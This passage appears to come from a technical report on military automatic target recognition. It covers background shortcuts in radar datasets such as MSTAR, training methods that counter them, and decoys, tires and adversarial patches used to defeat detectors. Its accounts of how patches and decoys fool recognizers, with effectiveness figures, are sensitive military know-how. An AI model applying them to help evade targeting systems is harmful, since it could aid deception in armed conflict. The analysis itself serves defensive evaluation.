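A vehicle causes its own radar shadow, so the shadow is evidence about the target, not part of the background. In the tests on MSTAR, the shadow's outline alone was often enough to identify the vehicle. A radar-absorbing coating makes the vehicle fainter, but the shadow remains because the coated vehicle still blocks the beam. A recognizer that uses the shadow is therefore not repeating the mistake in the Dreyfus version of the tank story, where the shadows depended on the weather and would have been there without any tanks.

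Being legitimate does not make the shadow reliable. Its horizontal length is

length = *h* / (tan *θ* − tan *s*)

where *h* is the vehicle's height, *θ* is the radar's depression angle and *s* is the angle at which the ground slopes down away from the radar. The 9.3-meter shadow in the earlier example, from a 2.5-meter vehicle and a radar at 15 degrees, stretches to 13.9 meters if the ground falls away at 5 degrees and shrinks to 7.0 meters if it rises at 5 degrees. A network trained only on flat ranges could mistake a slope for a taller or lower vehicle. Trees and walls can also interrupt the shadow or cover it with their own. Developers should therefore report accuracy with and without the shadow, and test on sloping ground.

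Fresh tracks come from vehicles, but the vehicle may have left. They can direct a search and may help distinguish tracked vehicles from wheeled ones. But pavement and frozen ground may show no tracks, and an army can make false ones with a tractor. Tracks can also become a shortcut during data collection. If a crew drives every vehicle into position just before photographing it, and photographs the empty ground on another day, a detector can learn that fresh tracks mean "vehicle". It could then miss a parked vehicle whose tracks the rain has washed away.

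A runway under a target makes it more likely to be an aircraft than a truck of similar brightness, because aircraft use runways almost everywhere. The runway is little help in identifying the type of aircraft, except to rule out types that need a longer one. If the collectors photographed each type at its own base, a network could learn the shortcut of identifying the type by recognizing the base. An opponent cannot easily move a runway, but could try to fool the network by parking a decoy on it.

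**Cloudy sky.** Tanks exist in all weather, so a cloudy sky in the training pictures only reflects when they were taken. The third question is not enough by itself here, because an army can't change the sky but can still defeat the network by moving its tanks in different weather. It may do so without knowing.

### A separate term or a learned one

Engineers disagree about which part of a system should handle context. In one design, the recognizer examines only the target and produces a likelihood ratio, while separate software calculates the prior odds from maps, roads and intelligence. In the other, a network receives the whole image and learns how much the surroundings matter.

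The main advantage of a separate term is that people can inspect and change it. If an army moves from Europe to a desert, engineers can give roads less weight without retraining the recognizer. Esch's team considered neural networks for its system but chose Bayesian inference, partly because the engineers could recalibrate the evidence. Esch warned that a system without this ability might be "left fighting the last war". According to his first paper, a change of region or enemy required new databases, rules and settings but no new software. An analyst can also see whether a report is based on the vehicle or mostly on the road beside it. Double counting is easier to prevent too, if the recognizer never receives the road as input.

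But someone has to collect and check the statistics on where military forces occur, which Levitt listed among the large tasks still ahead. Human experts can also choose the wrong rules, as the disappointing results with formations show. And the target can never be completely separated from its background, because the recognizer needs some of the ground to find the vehicle's edge.

A learned term needs no map, can include relationships that no expert has listed, and can adapt them to the picture. For example, a network can learn from examples to rely more on the surroundings when a vehicle is half hidden than when it is in plain view. In *Combat Identification of Synthetic Aperture Radar Images using Contextual Features*, Situ improved accuracy with both approaches, by combining contextual features with other evidence in a Bayesian network and by adding them directly to a template-matching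 program. Because both improved accuracy, it is hard to claim that only one design can work.

The argument against letting a network learn context freely is that training rewards it for using either road or grass if both predict the label. Training on whole images cannot determine whether there is a reason for the association or whether an enemy can change it. Developers have to check this by swapping backgrounds and testing on new scenes, and when conditions change, they may need new images to correct the network.

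For naming vehicles, the separate design seems clearly better, because the surroundings add little legitimate information and the radar results show how much harm they can do. For detection, the choice depends more on how varied the training scenes are. A network may learn sound rules about terrain if it is trained in many regions, but with only three test ranges it will probably learn features specific to those sites.

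Either design can give context too much weight. The Army system's no-go mask in effect set the prior odds to zero, so no likelihood ratio could raise them. If an error in the map placed a firm track inside a marsh, the system would delete a tank on that track however clearly the radar showed it. Prior odds of 1 to 100,000 would still suppress vague shapes, but an image clear enough for a likelihood ratio of 10,000 would yield a probability of about 9%, enough to send it to an analyst. Olzak's viewers suggest another safeguard. They searched the roads first and then looked elsewhere, so when a tank was in a field, their expectations mostly slowed them down, and some of them still found it.

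## Collecting data and training so that the target counts

A network cannot learn to associate a patch of grass with howitzers if tanks, trucks and howitzers have all stood on it, so armies can prevent many background shortcuts by planning data collection well. After the vehicles leave the range, engineers can only edit the images or change the training, and both have side effects.

### A plan for four vehicles

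Suppose an army has a tank, a truck, a howitzer and a bulldozer, and can fly a sensor over four sites on each of four days. The easiest plan is to leave each vehicle at its own site. That gives 16 sessions, and in all of them a classifier could identify the vehicle from the site alone.

The plan below also takes 16 sessions. It is a Latin square, a grid in which every vehicle appears once in each row and once in each column. The times of day form a second square, arranged so that every vehicle also appears once at each time.

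| | Site A | Site B | Site C | Site D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Tank, 8 a.m. | Truck, 11 a.m. | Howitzer, 2 p.m. | Bulldozer, 5 p.m. |
| Day 2 | Truck, 2 p.m. | Tank, 5 p.m. | Bulldozer, 8 a.m. | Howitzer, 11 a.m. |
| Day 3 | Howitzer, 5 p.m. | Bulldozer, 2 p.m. | Tank, 11 a.m. | Truck, 8 a.m. |
| Day 4 | Bulldozer, 11 a.m. | Howitzer, 8 a.m. | Truck, 5 p.m. | Tank, 2 p.m. |

The extra work is moving each vehicle three times, or 12 moves in all. In return, the site, the day or the hour by itself no longer helps identify the vehicle, because all four vehicles remain equally likely. The same is true of anything that depends on only one of them, such as the soil at a site or the height of the sun. To train a detector, the crew should also photograph each spot empty just before and after the session. Pictures with and without vehicles then cover the same sites and days at nearly the same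 hours, so the detector cannot use sunshine to tell them apart, the way the one in the tank story does.

Any two of site, day and hour still determine the vehicle. For example, only the howitzer stood at site A at 5 p.m. A network that memorized how the ground looked in each of the 16 sessions could identify every vehicle from the ground alone. Repeating the plan in another week, with every vehicle in a different place in the grid, would pair each combination of site and hour with two different vehicles.

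At sites A and C, the truck arrives the day after the tank, so the network could also learn to use tank tracks as a cue for the truck unless the truck parks on fresh ground. If the army has only one tank and the network learns to recognize it by its dents, rotating the vehicles among sites won't fix the problem.

The army should randomly assign vehicles, sites and days to places in the grid. The grid balances the differences the planners know about, and random assignment helps balance the ones they don't. For example, if the grass is wet or dry at random in each session, the chance that wetness separates the tank from the truck falls from one half with one session per vehicle to less than 1% with four sessions per vehicle.

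The crew should record the site, date, hour, weather and sensor settings for every image, so that developers can split the images by any of them. In this plan, holding out a site makes an especially hard test. If developers hold out site D, the training images from day 1 show every vehicle except the bulldozer, which was at site D that day. A network that has learned to recognize the day will tend to rule out the bulldozer when it is tested on the day 1 images from site D, even though they show the bulldozer. A good score is therefore strong evidence that the network ignores the day, but the network may do better in the field than a poor score suggests.

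Software can also create a shortcut after the flight. In *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023) noticed that in the ready-made MSTAR image files for a 30-degree depression angle, the ground was much brighter around the BRDM-2 than around the 2S1. A network trained and tested on such files averaged 97.2% accuracy, but it scored 65.3% on test images the researchers made from the raw data with balanced contrast. When they balanced the training images as well, accuracy was 88.5%. A network could evidently tell the vehicles apart without the brightness cue, though less accurately, but training on the original files did not require it to. Developers should keep the raw data and process every class the same way.

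### Cutting out the target

If vehicles in a collection are already linked to places, the most direct remedy is to blank out everything except the target, both in training and in use. Shaya's square window raised accuracy on new scenes by 8 points and requires only the vehicle's rough position. A tighter outline would remove more of the ground, but a person or a program would have to draw it on every new image.

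Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, measured the effect of imperfect outlines on MSTAR. They trained the same kind of network on vehicles cut out in two ways, using either outlines calculated from computer models of the vehicles or outlines that a program found in the images. The table compares these with their own method, which needs no outlines when it is used. The last three columns give the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when they changed the clutter in the test images.

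| Training method | Accuracy on normal test | Clutter swapped | Clutter 3 dB darker | Clutter 3 dB brighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines from vehicle models | 97.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outlines found by a program | 95.2% | 40.9 | 16.1 | 44.8 |
| Peng and colleagues' method | 97.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 | 17.5 |

The zeros in the top row are inevitable because that network never receives any clutter. They also can't be achieved in the field, since an analyst would have to know what the vehicle is before choosing the right model. The program relied on the contrast between vehicle and ground to draw its outlines, so changing the ground spoiled the outlines, which in turn spoiled the network's answers.

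Blanking the surroundings also discards roads, tracks and other legitimate evidence, which separate software would then have to supply.

### Pasting targets onto other ground

Pasting targets onto random backgrounds keeps some ground in the image but breaks its link with the label. Geng and colleagues cut the empty scenes recorded for MSTAR into 1,159 chips showing buildings, trees, roads, streams, parking lots and grass. They split 175 of these into a training pool and a testing pool. For five vehicle types, they kept the vehicle and its shadow in each image and replaced everything else with a random chip from the matching pool.

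Four networks trained on the original images scored 98% or more on the original test images but only 39% to 55% on the swapped ones, where chance was 20%. Training on swapped images raised accuracy on the swapped test images to 87% to 98%, and training on two differently swapped copies of each image raised it to 92% to 98%.

None of the test backgrounds appeared in training, so the networks could not have memorized them. But both the training and test images had a seam around the vehicle, and the seam's shape came from a computer model of the correct vehicle. A network could have used the seam as a clue, and Geng and colleagues did not report a control with the outlines alone. They also did not test the retrained networks on unedited pictures of vehicles in new places.

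### Contrastive training

Peng and colleagues also edited the background, but they explicitly trained the network to produce similar internal results for the original and the edited image. Their method has four steps:

1. Start with a network already trained on the original images.
2. Copy each training image *x*, keeping the target and shadow. Replace the clutter with random noise in about 80% of the copies and with black in the others. Call the copy *x*′.
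3. Run both versions through the network and compare the channels of its last convolutional layer, the same kind of pattern grids that Grad-CAM uses.
4. Adjust the network's weights so that it classifies both versions correctly and the channels differ less.

In symbols, training minimizes

½ [CE(*x*, *y*) + CE(*x*′, *y*)] + *λ* × (1/*C*) Σ *w*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

where CE is the cross-entropy error for the correct label *y*, *C* is the number of channels, and *d*ⱼ is the average squared difference between the two versions in channel *j*. The number *λ*, which Peng and colleagues set to 1, determines how much the differences count. Each weight *w*ⱼ is *d*ⱼ divided by the average of all the *d* values, so the channels most sensitive to clutter count most. For example, two channels with differences of 1 and 3 get weights of 0.5 and 1.5. The penalty is then (0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 3)/2 = 2.5, compared with 2 for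 a plain average.

They tested six networks on MSTAR. Retraining changed accuracy on the normal test by at most 1.3 points. When they replaced the test clutter with real clutter from MSTAR's empty scenes, the original networks lost 48 to 73 points of accuracy, while the retrained ones lost at most 5. Retraining also cut clutter's Shapley share of the score from 24–44% to 5–9%.

The retrained networks had never processed vehicles on this replacement ground, so what they learned from noise and black backgrounds carried over to real clutter. They performed less well when the researchers brightened the clutter by 3 decibels. The three networks designed for radar lost at most 5 points, but the three designed for photographs still lost 17 to 22. The original networks had never processed edited images, so their losses may also overstate their reliance on clutter.

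Penalizing the differences improved accuracy on real replacement clutter by more than 4 points over training on the edited copies alone. The weights *w*ⱼ added only about 0.3 points to that, so a plain average would do almost as well. The main practical advantage is that developers need outlines only for the training images, where they already know the vehicle. But Peng and colleagues worry that networks so focused on the target may be more vulnerable to interference with the target itself.

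### Causal regularization

Dong and colleagues tried to do without outlines altogether. In their method, one network extracts a set of features *F* from the image, and a second network produces weights *α* that strengthen some features and weaken others. A shared final layer classifies the image from both the original and the reweighted features. Training minimizes

CE(*F*, *y*) + *λ* Σ CE(*α*ₜ*F*ₜ, *y*)

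where the sum runs over groups of features *F*ₜ, each with its own weights *α*ₜ. A *λ* of 0.1 worked best.

The idea comes from causal inference, where a researcher can remove a background's influence by averaging over all backgrounds, regardless of which ones appeared with the target. Dong and colleagues instead average over groups of features from the same image. The formula gives the second network no information about which features come from the ground, so if the ground predicts the label, strengthening the ground features also lowers the error.

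The method raised the accuracy of four networks on the standard MSTAR test by 0.9 to 5.8 points. One of them, VGG16, also improved from 96.4% to 98.4% on images from a steeper angle and from 90.9% to 94.0% on variants of the T-72 that were not in its training set. None of these tests measures reliance on the background. In the standard test, the clutter around each vehicle matches the training clutter, and Dong and colleagues did not test the networks on other clutter. The method's second network is a full VGG16, so the gains may come partly from its extra capacity.

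### Weighting the worst combination

The remaining method uses exceptions already present in the data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto pictures of water and land. They mostly matched each bird with its usual background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land.

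Ordinary training minimizes the average error, to which those 56 pictures contribute very little. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, divides the pictures into the four combinations of bird and background and minimizes the error of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize over *θ*: max over *g* of [average error of network *θ* on group *g*]

The program keeps a weight *q* for each group. After each picture, it multiplies that group's weight by e^(*η* × error), where *η* is a small constant, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the network in proportion to the group's weight. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5, and a picture from the first gives an error of 0.1 while a picture from the second gives an error of 2. With *η* = 0.5, the weights become 0.28 and 0.72, so the network now learns more from the second group, where its error is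 larger.

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ordinary training and with a simpler method that draws training pictures from each group equally often. They tuned all three for the worst group.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Equal sampling achieved most of the improvement and reduced average accuracy less, so it is a sensible first attempt, but it is not always enough. In a task with pairs of sentences, it did slightly worse than ordinary training on the worst group, while group DRO did 11 points better.

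Group DRO also needs unusually strong measures against overfitting, such as a large penalty on the network's weights or stopping training early. Otherwise, a big network can memorize all 56 exceptions, and the training error is then nearly zero in every group, which leaves the method nothing to correct. With standard settings, group DRO reached only 76.9% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group.

The method requires a background label for every training picture, but the trained network doesn't need labels when it is used. For a military collection, the crew's site records can supply them. But if each vehicle was photographed only at its own site, there are no pictures of it at the other sites, and no weighting can make up for that. The Latin square avoids this problem by filling all 16 combinations of vehicle and site equally. Waterbirds has the same two types of background in training and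 testing, so the results don't show how the network would handle a third, such as snow.

### Simulated images and new scenes

Simulation can remove the correlation between vehicle and ground without any flights. Geng and colleagues used SAMPLE, a collection that pairs measured radar images of ten vehicle types with simulated ones. Four networks trained only on simulated images correctly classified 80.4% to 91.9% of the measured images. Adding copies with different contrast raised this to between 84.5% and 94.5%.

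Because these networks were trained without measured grass backgrounds, their scores are better evidence that they recognized the vehicles or their shadows than a score of 99% on the standard MSTAR test would be. But the simulated backgrounds are much fainter than real ones, and Geng and colleagues think varying the contrast helped mainly by making that difference irrelevant. They do not expect varying the contrast to help networks trained only on measured images.

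*Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion* (Jang, Cho and Kim, 2025) addresses the shortage of outlines by training a network to divide each ATRNet-STAR chip into target and background without showing it any. Overlap, the area shared by the predicted and reference targets divided by the total area they cover, averaged 36.8% on the random split and 28.5% on the scene split. The best earlier method tested reached 24.7% on the new scenes. At 28.5% overlap, a predicted region the same size as the vehicle would cover only about 44% of it. The paper does not report whether the separation improved recognition.

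The results of Peng, Dong and Geng all come from MSTAR or from SAMPLE, whose measured images are taken from MSTAR, so none of them shows how a method performs at a new site. Shaya suggests comparing how well several methods handle a change of scene, including pasting vehicles onto other ground, dimming the background in steps, and penalizing a network for attending to areas outside the vehicle's box. ATRNet-STAR's scene split could be used for this comparison. A new method would justify the extra work only if it beat the 30.8% that Shaya's network reached with a simple square window.

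## Decoys and camouflage against machine recognizers

Vehicles may happen to stand on ground that misleads a recognizer, but an opponent can also put them there deliberately. The earlier rule with two cues, for example, recognizes only 10% of tanks on truck ground, so an opponent could defeat it by parking every tank there. The rule also makes decoys easier to make, because it would accept as tanks about 90% of dummies that stood on tank ground but were shaped more like trucks, whereas a rule that used only shape would accept 31%.

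The opponent needs some idea of which surroundings the recognizer associates with which target. An association with the grass on a particular test range would be hard to discover, but one between aircraft and airfields is easy to guess.

Other methods of deception do not depend on the background. Nets, branches and heat-suppressing paint hide the target's own signature, meaning the shape, heat or echo that a sensor records. An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to mislead a particular network. It can lie on or beside the target and may look meaningless to a person. A recognizer that did not use the background would resist a change of setting, but a net over the vehicle or a patch on its roof could still defeat it.

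### Wooden launchers and painted aircraft

In 2022 Ukraine set out wooden copies of HIMARS, a US-made mobile rocket launcher. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces using dummy HIMARS to lure Russian missiles*, which summarizes a Washington Post report, explains that the copies could look just like the real thing through a Russian drone's lens. The drones sent the copies' positions to cruise-missile ships in the Black Sea. An anonymous senior Ukrainian official said that the copies drew at least ten missiles in a few weeks. According to DW, such attacks also reveal where Russia keeps its weapons.

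Michigan Public (2022) attributes a similar claim to Ben Hodges, a former commander of the US Army in Europe. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024), a US diplomat remarks that Russia had claimed to hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. Russian crews could have been destroying decoys, or they could have been exaggerating. Ukraine's General Staff declined to discuss the subject.

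The accounts of the wooden launchers describe drone video and don't mention a machine recognizer, so they are evidence, mostly from interested parties, that the copies fooled people. Inflatable decoys are also widely available. According to Kyiv Post, the company Inflatech copies more than 30 types of vehicle, including Abrams, Leopard and T-72 tanks, but this doesn't show that any recognizer mistakes the copies for real tanks.

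Painted aircraft are the clearest example of a real setting around a false target. Russian crews have painted outlines of fighters on airfield concrete. Ukrinform's *Russia applying decoy to save warplanes from Ukrainian strikes* reports that the UK Ministry of Defence had seen them at Kirovskoe in occupied Crimea and at least 12 other bases. In RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields*, the airpower specialist Justin Bronk says they are "likely" meant to divert attack drones with simple cameras that look for aircraft shapes. According to The Aviationist's *Russian Helicopters Land On Painted Decoy Fighter Silhouettes Undermining Deception Attempt* (2024), the paintings have probably prevented some attacks.

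A decoy does not have to be very convincing to be useful. Suppose an airfield has 10 real aircraft and 20 paintings of aircraft, and a recognizer reports 90% of the real ones but only 45% of the paintings. It then reports nine of each, so half of its reports are false.

### Tires on bombers

In August 2023, satellite pictures showed tires on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels, a Russian air base. Avionews' *Russia* reported that some industry experts thought the tires might be improvised protection against air attack. The War Zone, a defense news site, argued that they were more likely meant to confuse image matching, in which a missile compares its sensor's picture with a stored library of targets.

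Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported this second explanation in 2024, saying that if you put tires on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats her remark as confirmation of Russia's purpose. However, Moore mentioned the tires as an example in a talk about retraining models. She named no missile or model and gave no error rate. The evidence here for an effect on machine recognizers is therefore a well-placed official's claim, and Russia's intention is still an inference.

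Tires change the appearance of the aircraft but not the airfield. If they work as Moore described, they would also work against a recognizer that ignored the background. They resemble the vivid stripes on Russian vehicles more than the painted fighters. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* mentions a similar measure at sea, where Russia's Black Sea Fleet blacked out large parts of its warships with infrared-suppressing paint. The site suggests that this would break up a ship's outline and prevent a match, but adds "at least that's the idea".

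Russian crews were still using tires more than a year later. DroneXL (2024) reports up to 20 on each wing of bombers at Olenya, an Arctic base, which suggests that somebody thought they were worthwhile, perhaps wrongly. According to Janes, Russia's defense ministry admitted that drone strikes in June 2025 set several aircraft on fire at two bases, including Olenya. This does not show that the tires failed, because judging them would require knowing which aircraft had tires and whether a person or a program was guiding each drone.

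### Patterns computed to mislead a network

Published experiments on adversarial patches provide much better measurements than the reports from the war. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) describes an early one on aircraft, carried out by the Dutch research organization TNO and several partners. The researchers pasted patches into satellite and aerial images and ran YOLOv2, a common detection network, on the results. They also tested patches of random noise of the same size, because covering part of an aircraft with any pattern makes it harder to detect.

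The researchers measured average precision, which combines how many of the aircraft a detector finds with how many of its reports are correct. A perfect detector scores 100%.

| Patch | Random noise | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The large pattern lowered the detector's score by 47 points compared with noise when it lay on the aircraft, but by only 16 when it lay beside it. The test was entirely digital, with no printed patches on real aircraft.

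Patterns that surround a target can hide it better than patches placed outside it. In *CBA*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) altered only the area around aircraft. They placed 18 model aircraft, at a scale of 1:400, on printed patterns and ran 20 detectors on photographs of them. Without a pattern, each detector's average confidence was between 0.71 and almost 1. With a pattern computed against the detector being tested, at least ten of the 20 detectors missed every aircraft, and the others had an average confidence of 0.44 or less. The researchers also tested patches made with the method of *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), placing them outside the aircraft. Average confidence stayed above 0.6 when each patch was tested on the detector it was computed to fool.

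An army usually doesn't know which detector its opponent uses, so it matters whether a pattern also works on detectors it was not computed against. One pattern hid all 18 aircraft from seven such detectors, but another lowered the confidence of one of the better detectors only from 0.90 to 0.89.

These physical tests used a tabletop, which is much easier to cover than an airfield. A 12.5-centimeter model at this scale represents a 50-meter aircraft, so the full-size pattern would have to cover a large part of the apron. In a separate digital test, Lian and colleagues placed their patterns beside aircraft instead of around them. Average precision fell from 100% to between 29% and 75% on the detectors for which they had computed the patterns.

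Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report results for real cars photographed from about 40 and 60 meters up. Their only detector, YOLOv3, had an average precision of 56.2% on the unaltered images. The last column of the table shows how much of the detector's usual score for a car remained with a printed patch in place, in two sets of trials with stationary cars in the sun.

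| Place of the pattern | Digital average precision, random pattern | Digital average precision, computed pattern | Score remaining in physical trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20.0% | 6.0% | 25% and 29% |
| Around the car | 27.3% | 7.5% | 43% and 75% |
| On two sides of the car | 39.7% | 10.9% | Not tested |

In the digital test, patterns around the car lowered the detector's score for the car the most, by 86% compared with 73% for patterns on the roof. In the physical trials, the roof patches worked better. Woo and Lee suggest this is because a roof patch moves with the car and stays visible, whereas small placement errors or a change of viewpoint can spoil patterns on the ground. Their explanation is plausible, but the physical result for patterns around the car rests on only two measurements. The caption of the physical results cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the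 measurements may not be new.

The random patterns are more informative about reliance on surroundings, because nobody designed them to exploit the network. Placing them around the cars halved average precision. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the computed patterns, and the detector's scores support this, since random patterns around the car lowered those scores by only 21%. But random patterns alone account for about 59% of the loss in average precision (28.9 of 48.8 points). This detector was evidently sensitive to what lay next to a car, though strips close to the car may also have made its edges harder to find.

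A computed pattern placed beside a target can fool a network even if the training data contained no link between terrain and label, because the network also uses pixels some distance away when it evaluates one spot. The pattern's success therefore doesn't prove that the network learned terrain as a cue. Testers still need to swap backgrounds to find that out.

### Several sensors and repeated looks

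A second sensor is an obvious way to check for a decoy. A painted fighter, for example, is flat, so it should not produce an aircraft's radar echo. But the public evidence for this defense consists mostly of statements by officers. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, says in The War Zone's article on Moore that an inflatable F-35 is no longer enough and that a decoy has to imitate a real aircraft's signature and daily activity. General Michael Guetlein of the US Space Force describes opponents who combine many sensors in one network, but neither general gives a measurement.

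How much a second sensor helps depends on how the software combines the reports. Suppose a camera and a thermal sensor each report 90% of real vehicles and 50% of decoys, and their errors are independent. If the software requires reports from both sensors, it accepts 81% of the vehicles and 25% of the decoys. If it requires a report from only one, it accepts 99% of the vehicles and 75% of the decoys. Requiring both works better against decoys, while accepting either works better against camouflage, so an opponent who uses decoys and camouflage together forces a compromise. Heating the decoys would also make the sensors' errors less independent.

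Repeated observation has exposed at least some of the painted aircraft. Business Insider compared satellite images of the Mozdok air base and found a white silhouette that cast no shadow and was missing from a picture taken more than six months earlier. Forces News' *Unhappy landings* describes real aircraft landing on top of the paintings. However, people made these comparisons, and a drone on a one-way flight has no time to wait for such evidence.

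Repeated looks help against patches only if the detector's errors vary from one look to the next. A detector that misses a car 80% of the time has a 67% chance of finding it at least once in five independent looks (1 − 0.8⁵). If the patch hides the car in every frame, five looks are no better than one. In the trials that Woo and Lee report, roof patches on moving cars still reduced the average score to between 29% and 34% of normal, so motion alone did not defeat the patches. Woo and Lee recommend checking for inconsistent detections across video frames, but did not test this.

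### Human review

People can reject false targets that a machine reports, but they can't review targets it misses. Adhikari and colleagues make this point about drone surveillance, where a detector selects what the operator sees. A patch that hides an aircraft from the detector therefore also hides it from the operator, even if the aircraft would be obvious to anyone looking at the picture. The random checks of unflagged pictures described earlier would give the operator some chance of finding it.

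An operator who sees the picture may also notice the patch, since many patches are brightly colored. When Adhikari and colleagues made their small patch less colorful, it became much less effective. But Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, set out to make patches that people would hardly notice, so operators can't depend on seeing a conspicuous pattern. The wooden launchers in Ukraine apparently deceived people too. The evidence for human review is strongest for crude decoys, such as the paintings without shadows.

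### Decoys and camouflage in the test set

The best evidence for any of these defenses comes from a TNO experiment with real camouflage. For *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) collected 303 photographs of military vehicles under branches, nets or multispectral camouflage, which is designed to work against several kinds of sensor. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of vehicles without camouflage. Its average precision was 86.6% on other uncamouflaged vehicles but only 56.8% on the camouflaged ones. A developer who tested only on uncamouflaged vehicles would have missed this 30-point loss.

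The researchers then used image-editing software to add artificial camouflage to the training pictures. This raised the score on real camouflage to 69.9%, recovering about 44% of the loss, without lowering the score on uncamouflaged vehicles. Drawing black bars across the training pictures instead raised the real-camouflage score to 62.6%, so part of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles.

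Against multispectral camouflage, however, which the software imitated poorly, the score fell from 75.4% to 70.9%. It rose to 76.5% after the researchers adjusted the software using 14 real examples. Most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicle was easy to see but its type was hard to identify. The results come from a single detector and may not apply to views from a drone.

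Developers could test a recognizer against decoys by photographing inflatable, wooden and painted targets in realistic settings. They should report the share of decoys it mistakes for real targets separately from ordinary false alarms, because an average that included thousands of empty fields would hide the errors on decoys.

Such a test set also goes out of date. Moore warned that if an army takes six months to retrain a model to cope with tires, the opponent can put something else on the wings the next day. Stein and colleagues' artificial camouflage imitated the three kinds used in the test, so their main result does not show how the detector would handle a new kind. To measure that, developers would have to test it on at least one form of deception left out of training.
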